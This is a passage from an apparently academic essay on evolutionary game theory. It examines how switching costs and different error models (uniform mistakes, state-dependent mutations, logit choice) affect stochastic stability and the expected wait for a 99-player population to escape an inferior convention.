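Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, turned mistake counting into a general test for stochastic stability that also bounds the expected wait. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of states from which play without mistakes always leads to it. The equilibrium's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population out of this basin, and its coradius is the number needed to reach it from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and as ε shrinks, the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε to the power of the coradius. In the pure coordination game, all-A has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40, so the wait is at most of order 1/ε^40.

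Sometimes the coradius makes the wait look much longer than it is. Suppose the 99 players can also choose C, a hybrid that works tolerably with both A and B. A player's payoff depends on the opponent's action as follows:

| | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing B earns | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Playing C earns | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Playing A earns | 0 | 5 | 7 |

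There are three strict equilibria, all-B, all-C and all-A, which pay 5, 6 and 7. Moving directly from all-B to all-A takes 57 simultaneous mistakes. But if 25 B-players err towards C, C becomes everyone's best reply, and once everyone is on C, another 25 mistakes make A the best reply. This route takes 50 mistakes, so the coradius of all-A is 50. Its radius is 43, because 43 A-players who err towards B make C the best reply. Since the radius is smaller than the coradius, we can't use the radius-coradius test to show that all-A is stochastically stable.

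Adding 25 and 25 overstates how hard it is to reach all-A, because the two sets of mistakes don't have to happen together. The population can rest at C between them. It takes 25 mistakes to leave C for A and 75 to leave it for B, so a population at C will almost certainly go on to A. Ellison's modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of each equilibrium where the path stops on the way. For all-A it is 25 + 25 − 25 = 25, which is less than 43. All-A is therefore stochastically stable, and the wait to reach it is of order 1/ε^25 at most, compared with 1/ε^57 for a direct jump.

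Ellison calls this step-by-step evolution and compares it to a mouse evolving into a bat, in a passage Norman quotes. If a wing took ten mutations and an animal with only some of them couldn't survive, we would have to wait for one mouse to have all ten at once. If an animal with one mutation does just as well as a normal mouse, the mutations can build up one by one. In the pure coordination game, play can't settle between all-B and all-A when switching is free, but the inertia band might allow it to when switching is costly.

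### How long the wait is

In the pure coordination game with ε = 0.1, about five of the 99 players err towards A in a typical period. The chance that 40 or more do so in the same period is about 4 in 10^26, so the expected escape time is about 2.5 × 10^25 periods, or nearly 60 million times the age of the universe if each period lasts one second.

The wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. In a small group, it's not that unusual for 40 per cent of the players to err at once. As the group grows, the share who err gets closer and closer to its average of 5 per cent, but the share needed for escape stays at 40 per cent. Each extra player multiplies the chance of escape by roughly

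(0.05/0.4)^0.4 × (0.95/0.6)^0.6 ≈ 0.57,

so the wait gets about ten times longer with every four extra players.

| Players | Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave B | Expected wait in periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 4 | 1,556 |
| 19 | 8 | 560,000 |
| 49 | 20 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| 99 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 199 | 80 | 5 × 10^49 |

Ellison raised this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), published the same year as the models by Young and by Kandori, Mailath and Rob. He concluded that when a large population meets at random, "play is determined largely by historical factors". Binmore and Samuelson work out a similar case in which 33 of 100 players must err at once. If each errs once in a thousand periods, the expected wait in the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model is about 1.7 × 10^72 periods. They also repeat Ellison's point that halving the error rate in this case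 makes the wait 2^33 (more than eight billion) times longer. In the population of 99, where escape takes 40 mistakes, cutting ε from 10 to 5 per cent makes the wait about 250 billion times longer.

This is awkward for the theory because stochastic stability describes what happens as mistakes become extremely rare. In the group of nine, fewer mistakes made the long-run prediction sharper, but the prediction also took longer to apply.

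### History matters until the population escapes

Hysteresis is compatible with a theory in which the population forgets its past, because the two apply to different lengths of time. Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four. In the short run, the population has barely moved from where it started, and in the medium run it begins to adjust. In the long run it reaches an equilibrium that depends on its starting point. Its history stops mattering only in what they call the ultralong run, once random shocks have moved it back and forth often enough. The "long-run equilibrium" of Kandori, Mailath and Rob belongs to the ultralong run.

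For the 99 players we can work out how fast the past fades. Let p be the chance per period that the population leaves B, q the chance that it leaves A, and b the share of time it spends on B in the long run. If the population starts on B, the probability that it is on B after t periods is

b + (1 − b)(1 − p − q)^t.

In the pure coordination game with ε = 0.1, b and q are practically zero and p is about 4 in 10^26. After 10^24 periods, the population is still on B with a probability of 96 per cent, so its history almost entirely determines where it is. After 10^27 periods, that probability is practically zero and the population's history no longer matters.

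The same reasoning applies to the hysteresis loop, where players who never err leave B only at a subsidy of 2. If players make mistakes, there is no exact threshold, because even a smaller subsidy lowers the tipping point and shortens the wait. At ε = 0.1 the waits are:

| Subsidy on A | A-players needed to tip the population | Expected wait in periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
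| 0.5 | 30 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 million |
| 1.5 | 10 | 38 |

Suppose a period is a day. If the government raises the subsidy in small steps and keeps it at each level for a year, the population will probably leave B at a subsidy of about 1.4. If it keeps each level for a thousand years, the population will probably leave at about 1.1. A tax raised in the same way will probably drive the population back from A to B at about 2.4 with one-year steps and about 2.1 with thousand-year steps. The range over which history matters is therefore 3.8 wide with one-year steps and 3.2 with thousand-year steps, compared with 5 when nobody errs.

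If a government could wait forever, it would see no hysteresis loop. The population would spend nearly all of its time on A if the tax on A were below 0.5, and nearly all of it on B if the tax were above 0.5, whatever had happened before. At a tax of 0.5, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of the theory point out that it predicts a long wait followed by a sudden move to the stable convention, rather than steady progress towards it. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, argues that norms typically last for a long time, even when the reasons for them have changed, and then shift quickly once enough people have moved, a pattern he calls punctuated equilibrium. Chinese foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a single generation. The 99 players behave in the same way. They stay on B for a very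 long time, with about five stray A-players in each period, and then nearly all move to A at once.

So a population's long stay on B doesn't refute the theory, but a long stay followed by a sudden shift isn't strong evidence for it either. The record would look much the same if mistakes played no role and an outside event ended the old norm.

Young's other 1996 article, *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Without one, he notes, two drivers who met on a road would have to get out and negotiate who goes on which side. He illustrates the theory with the history of left-hand driving in Europe. One of the last big changes in that history was Sweden's move from the left to the right on a single day in September 1967. The change was sudden, but it happened because parliament had passed a law, not because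 of drivers' mistakes.

A different reply is that 99 people who all meet at random and err independently are an unfavourable case, since people often coordinate in much smaller groups. If the group of nine reconsiders once a week, with ε = 0.1, its expected escape time of 1,556 periods is about 30 years. Of 1,000 such groups that started on B, about 630 would have left it within 30 years and about 965 within a century. Over such periods, neighbouring groups could easily have different norms by chance alone. Young emphasises this point in a survey, and mentions that American doctors in different regions treat some conditions very differently, even where the treatments cost the same.

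People's departures from a norm may not be independent, either. In the 1996 paper with the property example, Young says new ideas can come from preachers, philosophers and other radicals, who can persuade many people at once, or from individuals who sometimes do things differently. Young thinks the second source is probably more important. The difference matters a lot for the escape time. If something persuades half of the 99 players about once a century to try A at the same time, the population escapes in about a century. If they only try A independently, the wait is the 2.5 × 10^25 periods calculated above.

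If a large population meets at random and its members err independently at a low rate, defenders of this view can explain why the population has not yet escaped the equilibrium, but they can shorten the wait only by changing the model. Ellison shortened it in the same 1993 paper by changing whom the players meet.

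## Whether switching costs trap a population or give it stepping stones

A switching cost can also shorten the wait, even when everyone still meets everyone else at random. Norman proved this for pure coordination games in a 2006 working paper, published in 2009. The cost makes players change strategy less often, which alone would lengthen the wait. But it also makes players who have strayed to A by mistake go back less often, and this second effect matters more when mistakes are rare.

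The mistakes are still uniform, at rate ε. Players who don't err now change action only if one round's gain from changing exceeds δ.

### A crossing in stages

In the pure coordination game with δ = 0.6, the inertia band runs from 28 to 51 A-players. If the population starts at all-B and 27 players try A in the same period, they all return to B in the next period, but if 28 try A, they stay.

The population now needs 24 more A-players, and they don't have to switch at the same time. If one B-player switches by mistake, nobody else reacts, and the population stays at 29 A-players until the next mistake. The same happens at every state in the inertia band, where a single mistake is enough to move the population in either direction. Once there are 52 A-players, everyone else switches to A.

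With the switching cost, a direct jump from all-B to the states where A takes over needs 52 mistakes, compared with 40 when switching is free. But the path there passes through 24 resting places, each with a radius of 1. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts these radii, which gives 52 − 24 = 28. As ε shrinks, the wait therefore grows no faster than 1/ε^28, compared with 1/ε^40 without the cost.

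A population that has reached 28 A-players can still fall back, since an A-player may make the next mistake. But 71 players are on B and 28 on A, so a random mistake is more likely to add an A-player than to remove one. If mistakes are rare enough to come one at a time, a population that reaches 28 A-players goes on to all-A about 59 per cent of the time.

Even a small switching cost can have some effect. In this game, δ = 0.031 is enough to make 39 A-players a resting place, which lowers the count of mistakes from 40 to 39. The cost needed is smaller in larger populations. Each further 0.1 of cost lowers the count by about two.

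### A lower order is not a short wait

At ε = 0.1, the chance that 28 or more of the 99 players err towards A in the same period is about 4 in 10^14. Some of these attempts fall back, so the expected escape time is about 30 trillion periods. This is nearly a trillion times shorter than the wait without a switching cost, but still almost a million years if each period lasts a second.

The wait still grows exponentially with the size of the population, though more slowly than without the cost. Every ten extra players add four to the number of mistakes needed without the cost, and 2.8 with δ = 0.6. The wait therefore gets ten times longer with every eight extra players instead of every four. Norman rightly presents this as only a partial answer to Ellison's complaint that large populations take too long.

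One might hope that a higher cost would do better still. According to Norman's theorem, raising the cost never raises the order of the wait, as long as the same equilibrium stays stochastically stable. But the theorem describes what happens as ε shrinks to zero. At a fixed error rate, a higher cost helps only up to a point:

| Switching cost δ | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | A-players needed before everyone moves to A | Expected wait to reach all-A at ε = 0.1 |
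| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^25 periods |
| 0.6 | 28 | 52 | 30 trillion |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 12 million |
| 1.5 | 10 | 70 | tens of thousands |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | billions |

The wait rises again because nobody responds to payoffs while the population is inside the band, so only mistakes move it. Each player changes action by mistake 5 per cent of the time, whichever action they are on, which pulls the population towards an even split. The number of A-players stays around 49 or 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. With δ = 0.6, the band ends at 51, so the population soon leaves it and moves to A. With δ = 1.5, the band ends at 69, about four standard deviations above that average. The population leaves all-B after about 38 periods and then spends tens of thousands of periods near an even split.

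A population stuck at an even split earns an average of 1.25 a round, since A-players average 1.5 and B-players average 1. It would earn 2 if everyone played B. A high switching cost can therefore free a population from lock-in but leave it worse off for a very long time.

If mistakes are rare enough, the waiting times again follow the order the theorem predicts. At ε = 0.001, the wait is about 10^20 periods with δ = 1.5 and about 2 × 10^11 with δ = 2. So for this population the theorem is a good guide at an error rate of 0.001 but a poor one at 0.1.

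### Mixed states as medium-run resting places

Norman had already described these mixed states in the 2003 paper as short- to medium-run equilibria. A population that starts in one is likely to stay there for a while, and to stay somewhere in the band for much longer. Norman took this as some support for the mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player picks A with probability 0.4 and which is unstable in most models of this kind. The support is limited because nothing draws the population towards that equilibrium, even though the band surrounds it. Uniform mistakes draw the population towards an even split, whatever the payoffs.

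*The Nash Equilibrium with Inertia in Population Games* (Gentile, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2019) defines a matching static concept, the inertial Nash equilibrium. This is a distribution of players over actions from which nobody gains by moving, counting the switching cost. The paper uses it to predict where a ride-hailing platform's drivers will be. It also shows that every Nash equilibrium is an inertial one, but that the inertial equilibria can have gaps between them. In the 99-player game, for example, 0 and 28 A-players are both inertial equilibria, but 14 is not.

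In the very long run, the population spends almost no time in mixed states when mistakes are rare. Norman uses a method of Young's that totals the mistakes needed to reach a given state from all the other resting states. The state with the lowest total is stochastically stable. With δ = 0.6, the total is 52 for all-A, 72 for all-B and 99 for every mixed state. As ε shrinks, the time spent in any one mixed state, relative to the time spent in all-A, shrinks like ε^47.

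### Shorter stays on A

The stepping stones also make it easier to leave all-A. Without a switching cost, 60 players have to err at once to dislodge the population from all-A. With δ = 0.6, 48 are enough, because they leave 51 players on A, which is inside the band. At ε = 0.1, the expected time before enough players first err at once falls from about 10^51 periods to about 10^35. Most of these interruptions are brief, because 51 is next to the band's upper edge and the population usually returns to A.

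Moving between the equilibria takes 12 fewer mistakes in each direction with the switching cost than without it. Norman's players therefore move much more often, but they divide their time between the two equilibria in nearly the same way. When mistakes are rare, the ratio of time spent on B to time spent on A is roughly (2/3) × (ε/2)^20 without the cost and (7/12) × (ε/2)^20 with it.

In the stag hunt, where B is risk-dominant, the switching cost makes the better equilibrium, all-A, much easier to leave. With δ = 0.6, the inertia band runs from 47 to 85 A-players. The cost lowers the number of mistakes needed to leave all-B from 66 to 47, and the number needed to leave all-A from 33 to 14. After 14 mistakes, the remaining 85 A-players are too few to make the others switch back, and further mistakes reduce their number until B takes over. At ε = 0.1, a population on all-A would stay there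 for about 10^18 periods without the cost and about 2,500 with it.

If the switching cost δ is high enough, stochastic stability no longer selects between equilibria. In the pure coordination game, a player who switches to B by mistake while everyone else plays A loses about 3 a round. If δ is at least that large, the player does not switch back, and no player in any other state switches except by mistake. Every state then persists until someone makes a mistake, and because a single mistake is enough to leave any state, all of them are stochastically stable. Norman thinks a cost this high begs the question by assuming the inertia that the model should explain.

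But Norman also concedes that such costs would be more interesting if players had a good reason to be myopic. The cost of relearning a keyboard easily exceeds the gain from one day's typing. For people who look only a day ahead, a cost of 3 is not extreme, and the model predicts that the population will drift as players make mistakes.

### When the cost runs one way

So far the switching cost has been the same in both directions. Norman (2003) points out that if moving from B to A has a cost and moving back has none, the population could be locked into the inferior standard even in the long run. Costs might be one-sided like this when people have to learn a new technology but still remember the old one.

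With a one-way cost on switching from B to A in the 99-player game, A-players still leave for B when 39 or fewer players are on A, so it takes 40 mistakes to leave all-B, as it did with free switching. But B-players return to A less readily, so it takes fewer mistakes than before to leave all-A. At δ = 1.2 it takes 36, fewer than the 40 needed to leave all-B, so all-B is the stochastically stable state. In a large population, all-B is stochastically stable when the one-way cost exceeds 1, which is how much more each player earns per round at all-A than at all-B.

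This is the clearest way for a switching cost to trap a population under uniform mistakes. Norman doubts that it fits technology, because players would presumably have to learn a technology only once, even though the population moves back and forth many times over the very long run. The objection is weaker if newcomers replace those who learned A, because the population then has to incur the cost again.

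### Which games the theorem covers

Norman's theorem covers pure coordination games with any number of actions, apart from knife-edge cases, and assumes that the same equilibrium is stochastically stable with and without the switching cost. The result on waiting times also holds for every coordination game with two actions, including the stag hunt. With more than two actions, some players may find it worth switching while others don't. The proof then also requires that players who move from any action to the current best reply don't make that reply less attractive to those who haven't moved.

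Norman gives a three-action coordination game that violates the condition. Each action earns 1 against itself. Action 1 earns 0.9 against action 2, action 2 earns 0.9 against action 3, and action 3 earns 0.9 against action 1. Every other pairing earns 0.

Suppose that 30 per cent of players are on action 1, 30 per cent on action 2 and 40 per cent on action 3, with payoffs of 0.57, 0.66 and 0.67. With free switching, everyone moves to action 3. With a switching cost of 0.05, the players on action 1 still move to action 3, because they gain 0.10, but those on action 2 stay, because they would gain only 0.01. With 30 per cent now on action 2 and 70 per cent on action 3, the payoffs are 0.93 and 0.70, so everyone on action 3 moves to action 2. The small switching cost changes which equilibrium the population reaches, even though no player makes a mistake.

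In some coordination games, a switching cost can change which equilibrium the population reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Norman's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so waits may still be shorter in games that don't meet it.

With two actions, the prediction of which equilibrium survives is more robust. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) treats switching costs with uniform mistakes as one of many rules in which a player's chance of changing action depends on what they would gain or lose. If every player follows some rule of this kind and players revise one at a time, everyone playing the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on any network, even when players have different costs. One-way costs fall outside this class because they depend on which action the player is leaving.

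Newton's result doesn't say that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one, and on some networks it isn't.

### Players on a ring

*Local Interactions under Switching Costs* (Jiang and Weidenholzer, 2016) studies how switching costs affect the spread of an action among players on a ring, where each meets only the nearest few on either side. Without a switching cost, the risk-dominant action spreads round the ring by itself from a small cluster of players, which is why escape is quick in Ellison's 1993 model.

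Suppose the 99 players stand on a ring and each plays the pure coordination game with two neighbours, earning the average of the two payoffs. Two adjacent players on B switch to A by mistake. Each now has one neighbour on A and one on B, so they earn 1.5 by playing A, against 1 for B, and stay on A. The B-players on either side of them also have one neighbour on each action and would gain 0.5 by switching. If δ is below 0.5, they switch, then their neighbours do, until everyone plays A. If δ is 0.6, they don't switch, and A doesn't spread.

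The cost has an equally large effect on a population that is already on A. With free switching, two adjacent players who switch to B by mistake soon return to A, since each gains 0.5 by doing so, but with δ = 0.6 they stay on B. A single stray player still returns under either convention, because a lone A-player gains 2 by returning to B and a lone B-player gains 3 by returning to A, and both gains exceed the cost. Leaving either all-A or all-B therefore takes two mistakes. After that, single mistakes can move the edges of the clusters one player at a time until the whole ring plays one action. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable.

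When the switching cost δ is between 0.5 and 2, the payoff difference between A and B does not affect players' decisions. Every player switches only if both neighbours are on the other action. This rule treats A and B identically, and so do uniform mistakes. In the long run the population must therefore spend as much time on B as on A, at any error rate, although everyone earns 3 on A and 2 on B.

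If the cost rises above 2, all-B is again easier to leave than all-A. A lone A-player among B-players would gain only 2 by switching back, which is less than the cost, so one mistake is enough to leave all-B. A lone B-player among A-players would gain 3 and still switches back, so leaving all-A takes two mistakes. All-A is again the only stochastically stable state until the cost exceeds 3, at which point players switch only by mistake.

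The prediction thus changes back and forth as the cost rises. Jiang and Weidenholzer prove that it can do so once for each neighbour a player has on one side. With two neighbours on each side, the pure coordination game gives this pattern:

| Switching cost δ | Stable with two neighbours | Stable with four neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.5 | all-A | all-A |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | all-A and all-B | all-A and all-B |
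| 0.75 to 1.75 | all-A and all-B | all-A |
| 1.75 to 2 | all-A and all-B | all-A and all-B |
| 2 to 3 | all-A | all-A |
| Above 3 | every state | every state |

This happens because mistakes come in whole numbers. In theory, all-A is always slightly harder to leave than all-B, but when a player has few neighbours, the numbers of mistakes needed to leave each often round to the same value. With δ = 0.6 and four neighbours, for example, a cluster of either action needs three adjacent players to survive. With δ = 1, an A-cluster needs only two, while a B-cluster still needs three.

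With more neighbours, the gap between the requirements becomes too large for rounding to eliminate. In this game, six neighbours are enough for all-A to be the only stable state at every cost between 0.5 and 3. Jiang and Weidenholzer recover Norman's result this way, since a large population in which everyone meets everyone is a ring with many neighbours. They add that the same rounding effect can appear in very small groups even if everyone meets everyone, such as a group of five, where each member has four neighbours.

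Jiang and Weidenholzer suggest that their result may help explain why inefficient standards survive, since people often coordinate with only a few others and switching is rarely free. Or it may count against the ring model, which no longer gives a clear prediction once switching has a realistic cost. The second reading seems more persuasive for the alternating pattern, which depends on everyone having the same number of neighbours and exactly the same cost. The halted spread is more general, because it needs only a cost larger than what the player at the edge of a cluster would gain by switching.

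A switching cost can raise welfare when the risk-dominant action isn't the payoff-dominant one, as Jiang and Weidenholzer note. In the stag hunt on the same ring, B spreads when switching is free, so players end up earning 2 each instead of 3. A player with one neighbour on each action earns 1.5 from A and 2 from B. With δ = 0.6, the switching cost exceeds the 0.5 gained by moving from A to B, so the player stays put and B doesn't spread. The same switching rule again applies to both actions, so the population spends half of its time on the better equilibrium instead of almost none.

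All of these counts assume that a mistake is equally likely no matter how much it lowers the player's payoff, even though a player who changes action by mistake also incurs the switching cost.

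## Whether costly mistakes are rarer, and why the answer turns on it

If all 99 players are on B, a player who tries A loses 2 that round, or 2.6 with a switching cost of 0.6. Under uniform mistakes these two errors are equally common, and that assumption allowed the switching cost to speed up the escape. But people may well be more careful when an error loses them more. If they are, the switching cost makes the first moves away from B rarer, and raising it could lengthen the wait.

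### Error rates that depend on where the population is

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the error rate vary with the state of the population, meaning how many players choose each action. They proved that the long-run prediction can then be anything that error-free play could sustain. The theorem requires only that errors make it possible to get from any state to any other, that play approach error-free play smoothly as the errors vanish, and that the chance of leaving a state depend only on the error rate in that state.

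In the pure coordination game, the population can therefore spend nearly all its time on A, nearly all on B, or divide its time between them in any proportion, depending on the pattern in which error rates approach zero.

Suppose players err at rate ε when A is the better reply, but at the lower rate ε^a when B is. Leaving all-A takes 60 errors, so its probability is of order ε^60. Leaving all-B takes 40 errors at the lower rate, so its probability is of order ε^(40a). If a is above 1.5, all-B is harder to leave and becomes the stochastically stable state. This would happen if players erred once in a hundred times near all-A and less than once in a thousand near all-B, provided that a stayed above 1.5 as errors became rarer.

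The widening gap is necessary because, as Bergin and Lipman point out, the prediction doesn't change if the two error rates are always in the same proportion. A constant factor can't make up for 20 extra errors once ε is small enough, though it can at realistic error rates. If players always err a tenth as often near all-B as near all-A, the population spends most of its time on A only when the error rate near all-A is below about 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the population spends nearly all of its time on B.

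There are good reasons for error rates to vary, since people probably experiment less when they are doing well and make more slips in complicated situations. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, the equilibria pay 8 and 6, and the one that pays 8 is risk-dominated. Players have little reason to experiment when everyone is earning 8, the highest payoff in the game, but players who earn 6 might experiment in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium. If errors near the better equilibrium vanish fast enough, that equilibrium is stochastically stable, which reverses the standard result. Bergin and Lipman argue that a prediction based on errors needs a theory of why people err, though they don't claim that people behave as in this example.

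### Which kinds of noise keep the standard result

In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) gives a condition on the errors that is enough for noisy learning to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. If A currently pays Δ more than B, a player in his model picks A over B with odds of e^(β·g(Δ)), where a higher β means fewer errors, and g never falls as Δ rises and is zero when the actions pay the same. The noise is skew-symmetric if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ). A player who would gain 1 by choosing A is then as likely to choose correctly as one who would gain 1 by choosing B, so the chance of a mistake depends on the size of the payoff difference and not on which action is better.

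Blume proves that with skew-symmetric noise, a large population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks. In the pure coordination game, Δ rises from −2 at all-B to 3 at all-A. The pull towards B while Δ is between −2 and 0 exactly cancels the pull towards A while Δ is between 0 and 2. The pull towards A while Δ is between 2 and 3 is not cancelled, so the population ends up at all-A. Conversely, for any noise that isn't skew-symmetric, there is some coordination game in which the population ends up at the risk-dominated equilibrium.

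Uniform mistakes are skew-symmetric, and so is the logit rule, under which g(Δ) = Δ. Overturning the risk-dominant prediction therefore requires a reason for people to err differently on the two actions even when the stakes are equal.

van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, took up the challenge of explaining errors. In their model players can make themselves err less, but at a cost, so they are more careful when they have more to lose. This makes errors rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which supports the standard result. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the cost of control isn't what drives this, and that it is enough for players to focus on payoff losses when they choose their error rates.

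This part of the dispute is about where the population ends up, which is the same under uniform mistakes and the logit rule. The two rules differ in how a switching cost changes how long it takes to get there.

### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, which quantal response equilibrium also uses, a player picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × its payoff), where β is again the player's precision. With β = 2 and no switching cost, a B-player in the pure coordination game who gets a chance to reconsider moves to A 1.8 per cent of the time when nobody else is on A, 12 per cent when 20 players are, and about 50 per cent at the tipping point. The first few errors are therefore the least likely, whereas under uniform mistakes the fortieth is as unlikely as the first.

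When errors that lose more payoff are rarer, counting errors doesn't measure how hard an escape is. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, use the total payoff loss along the way instead. When β is large, an error that loses L has a probability of about e^(−βL), so the probability of a series of errors depends on the sum of their losses. With more than two actions, an escape could mix several kinds of error. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that in a large class of coordination games, the most likely escape from a convention in a large population repeats a single kind of error, in which people switch from the established action to the same alternative.

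Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, calculate waiting times by first letting the noise shrink to zero and then letting the population grow. They also find that the route from one equilibrium to another can be less direct than the route out of the first. In some games with three actions, the most likely route goes through the third action and then through a mixture of all three. With only A and B, there is a single route, and the calculation is short.

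### The escape barrier with a switching cost

The formula below is an original calculation, not a published result. It assumes that each turn one randomly chosen player reconsiders and applies the logit rule to payoffs, after deducting δ from the payoff of changing action. In the formula, m is the loss to a lone A-player when everyone else is on B (here 2), and s is the rate at which A's advantage grows with the share x of players on A (here 5).

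A B-player who moves to A loses m + δ − sx. An A-player who goes back to B loses sx − m + δ, if this is positive, and otherwise gains by going back. The climb from all-B has two parts:

- Below the inertia band, where x is less than (m − δ)/s, A-players go back without any error. Each extra A-player has to err at a loss of m + δ − sx. Adding these losses up to the band's lower edge gives (m − δ)(m + 3δ)/(2s) per member of the population.
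- Inside the band, going back is an error too. What matters there is how much worse an error towards A is than an error towards B, and the difference is 2(m − sx). Adding this up from the lower edge to the tipping point, m/s, gives δ²/s.

Past the tipping point, errors towards A are the cheaper ones, so the rest of the climb adds nothing. For δ below m, the wait therefore grows roughly like e^(Nβc), where N is the number of players and

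c = (m² + 2mδ − δ²) / (2s).

In the pure coordination game, c is 0.40 without a switching cost and 0.604 with a switching cost of δ = 0.6. The switching cost therefore makes the wait longer, which is the opposite of Norman's theorem for uniform mistakes.

Players still don't gain by switching when the population is inside the band, but under the logit rule the population tends to drift back towards B. Suppose 30 players are on A, which is inside the band. Under uniform mistakes, the population drifts slightly towards A because more players are on B. Under the logit rule, a B-player loses about 1.1 by moving to A, while an A-player loses only about 0.1 by moving to B. At β = 2, an A-player who gets a turn therefore moves to B 44 per cent of the time, while a B-player moves to A only 10 per cent of the time.

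The same thing happens in the stag hunt and for both directions of escape. The table compares the share of players who must err under uniform mistakes with the value of c under the logit rule:

| Leaving | Uniform, no cost | Uniform, δ = 0.6 | Logit, no cost | Logit, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-B, pure coordination | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| all-A, pure coordination | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
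| all-B, stag hunt | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| all-A, stag hunt | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

(The two no-cost figures for leaving all-B agree only because m happens to be 2.)

Once δ reaches m, the whole range from all-B to the tipping point is inside the band, and c stops rising at m²/s, or 0.8 here. A switching cost can therefore at most double the exponent. Under the logit rule, a high switching cost also doesn't stop the theory from selecting an equilibrium. All-A remains the only stochastically stable state because errors towards the higher-payoff action still involve a smaller payoff loss, whereas under uniform mistakes every state is stochastically stable once δ reaches 3.

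### Checking the formula as a chain

We can check this without any approximation, because the number of A-players changes by at most one per turn. Blume uses chains of this kind, in which the long-run odds between neighbouring states equal the chance of moving up from the lower one divided by the chance of moving down from the upper one. Multiplying these ratios together, and adding up the time spent at each state, gives the expected wait. For the 99 players starting on B:

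| Precision β | Chance that a lone player tries A, no cost | Same, δ = 0.6 | Expected wait, no cost | Expected wait, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.55% | 2 × 10^10 turns | 4 × 10^22 turns |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 10^44 | 2 × 10^76 |

Each player moves about once every 99 turns. At β = 2, the switching cost makes the wait to escape the locked-in equilibrium about two trillion times longer. Under uniform mistakes at ε = 0.1, the same cost makes it nearly a trillion times shorter.

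The waits are far below e^(Nβc), which would be about e^79, or 10^34, at β = 2 without a switching cost. The formula leaves out the enormous number of different groups of players that could make the errors. But it correctly predicts how fast the wait grows as players become more precise. For large β, each extra unit of β multiplies the chain's wait by about e^61 with the cost and e^41 without it, compared with e^60 and e^40 in the formula. The difference per player disappears as the population grows.

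Letting players move one at a time does not cause the reversal. With uniform mistakes and one player reconsidering per turn, errors inside the band are equally likely in both directions, so in the limit of rare errors only the climb to the band's lower edge matters. The length of that climb, (m − δ)/s, falls from 0.40 to 0.28 as before.

A cost κ that players pay only when they move from B to A can trap the population in all-B. For κ below 3, the same method gives an exponent of (m² + 2mκ + κ²/2)/(2s) for leaving all-B and (M² − κ²/2)/(2s) for leaving all-A, where M is the loss to a lone B-player, 3 in this game. The exponents are both 0.85 at κ = 1, and above that all-B is the stochastically stable state. Uniform mistakes gave the same threshold, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether costlier errors are rarer.

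### How much rarer errors would have to be

Norman addresses this problem in the last section of the 2006 paper by letting the error rate ε fall as the switching cost rises. If escape needs k errors, the logarithm of the wait grows in proportion to k × ln(1/ε). A switching cost lowers k but may raise ln(1/ε), so it shortens the wait only if k falls by a larger proportion than ln(1/ε) rises.

In the pure coordination game, a switching cost of δ = 0.6 lowers k from 40 to 28, but it may also make mistakes rarer. If players chose at random 10 per cent of the time without the cost, the two effects would balance when the cost cut that rate to roughly 3.5 per cent. With a smaller cut, the population would still escape sooner than it would without the cost.

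Norman also shows that escape is still faster if the cost's effect on the error rate is of a smaller order than ε × ln ε as errors vanish, and considers this a mild requirement. The logit rule doesn't meet it, because the probability of an error is about e^(−β × loss). A small increase in δ therefore lowers that probability by an amount proportional to βε, and ε × ln ε is also proportional to βε. Whether escape is faster under logit thus depends on the sizes of the two effects. The climb to the lower edge of the band takes 30 per cent fewer errors than it does without a cost, but the average loss per error rises from 1.0 to 1.9.

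The result isn't special to the logit rule either. Norman sketches a model in which each player draws a new switching cost every period from a normal distribution centred on δ, and the noise vanishes as the variance of the draws shrinks to zero. For this model with one player moving at a time, the method above replaces βc with ((m + δ)³ − 2δ³)/(6s) divided by the variance. For the 99 players, the quantity before dividing by the variance rises from 0.27 to 0.57 as δ goes from 0 to 0.6. The wait grows even more sharply than under the logit rule, because draws far from the mean of a normal distribution are extremely rare.

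The theorem about stepping stones depends on errors being mostly unrelated to the switching cost. This could be true of some errors, since someone who misremembers which file format the office uses doesn't weigh the cost of converting. But someone who deliberately tries out a new keyboard surely notices the effort. Experimentation is the usual interpretation of errors in these models, and it is the kind of error most likely to become rarer when switching costs rise.

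### When coordinated players never err

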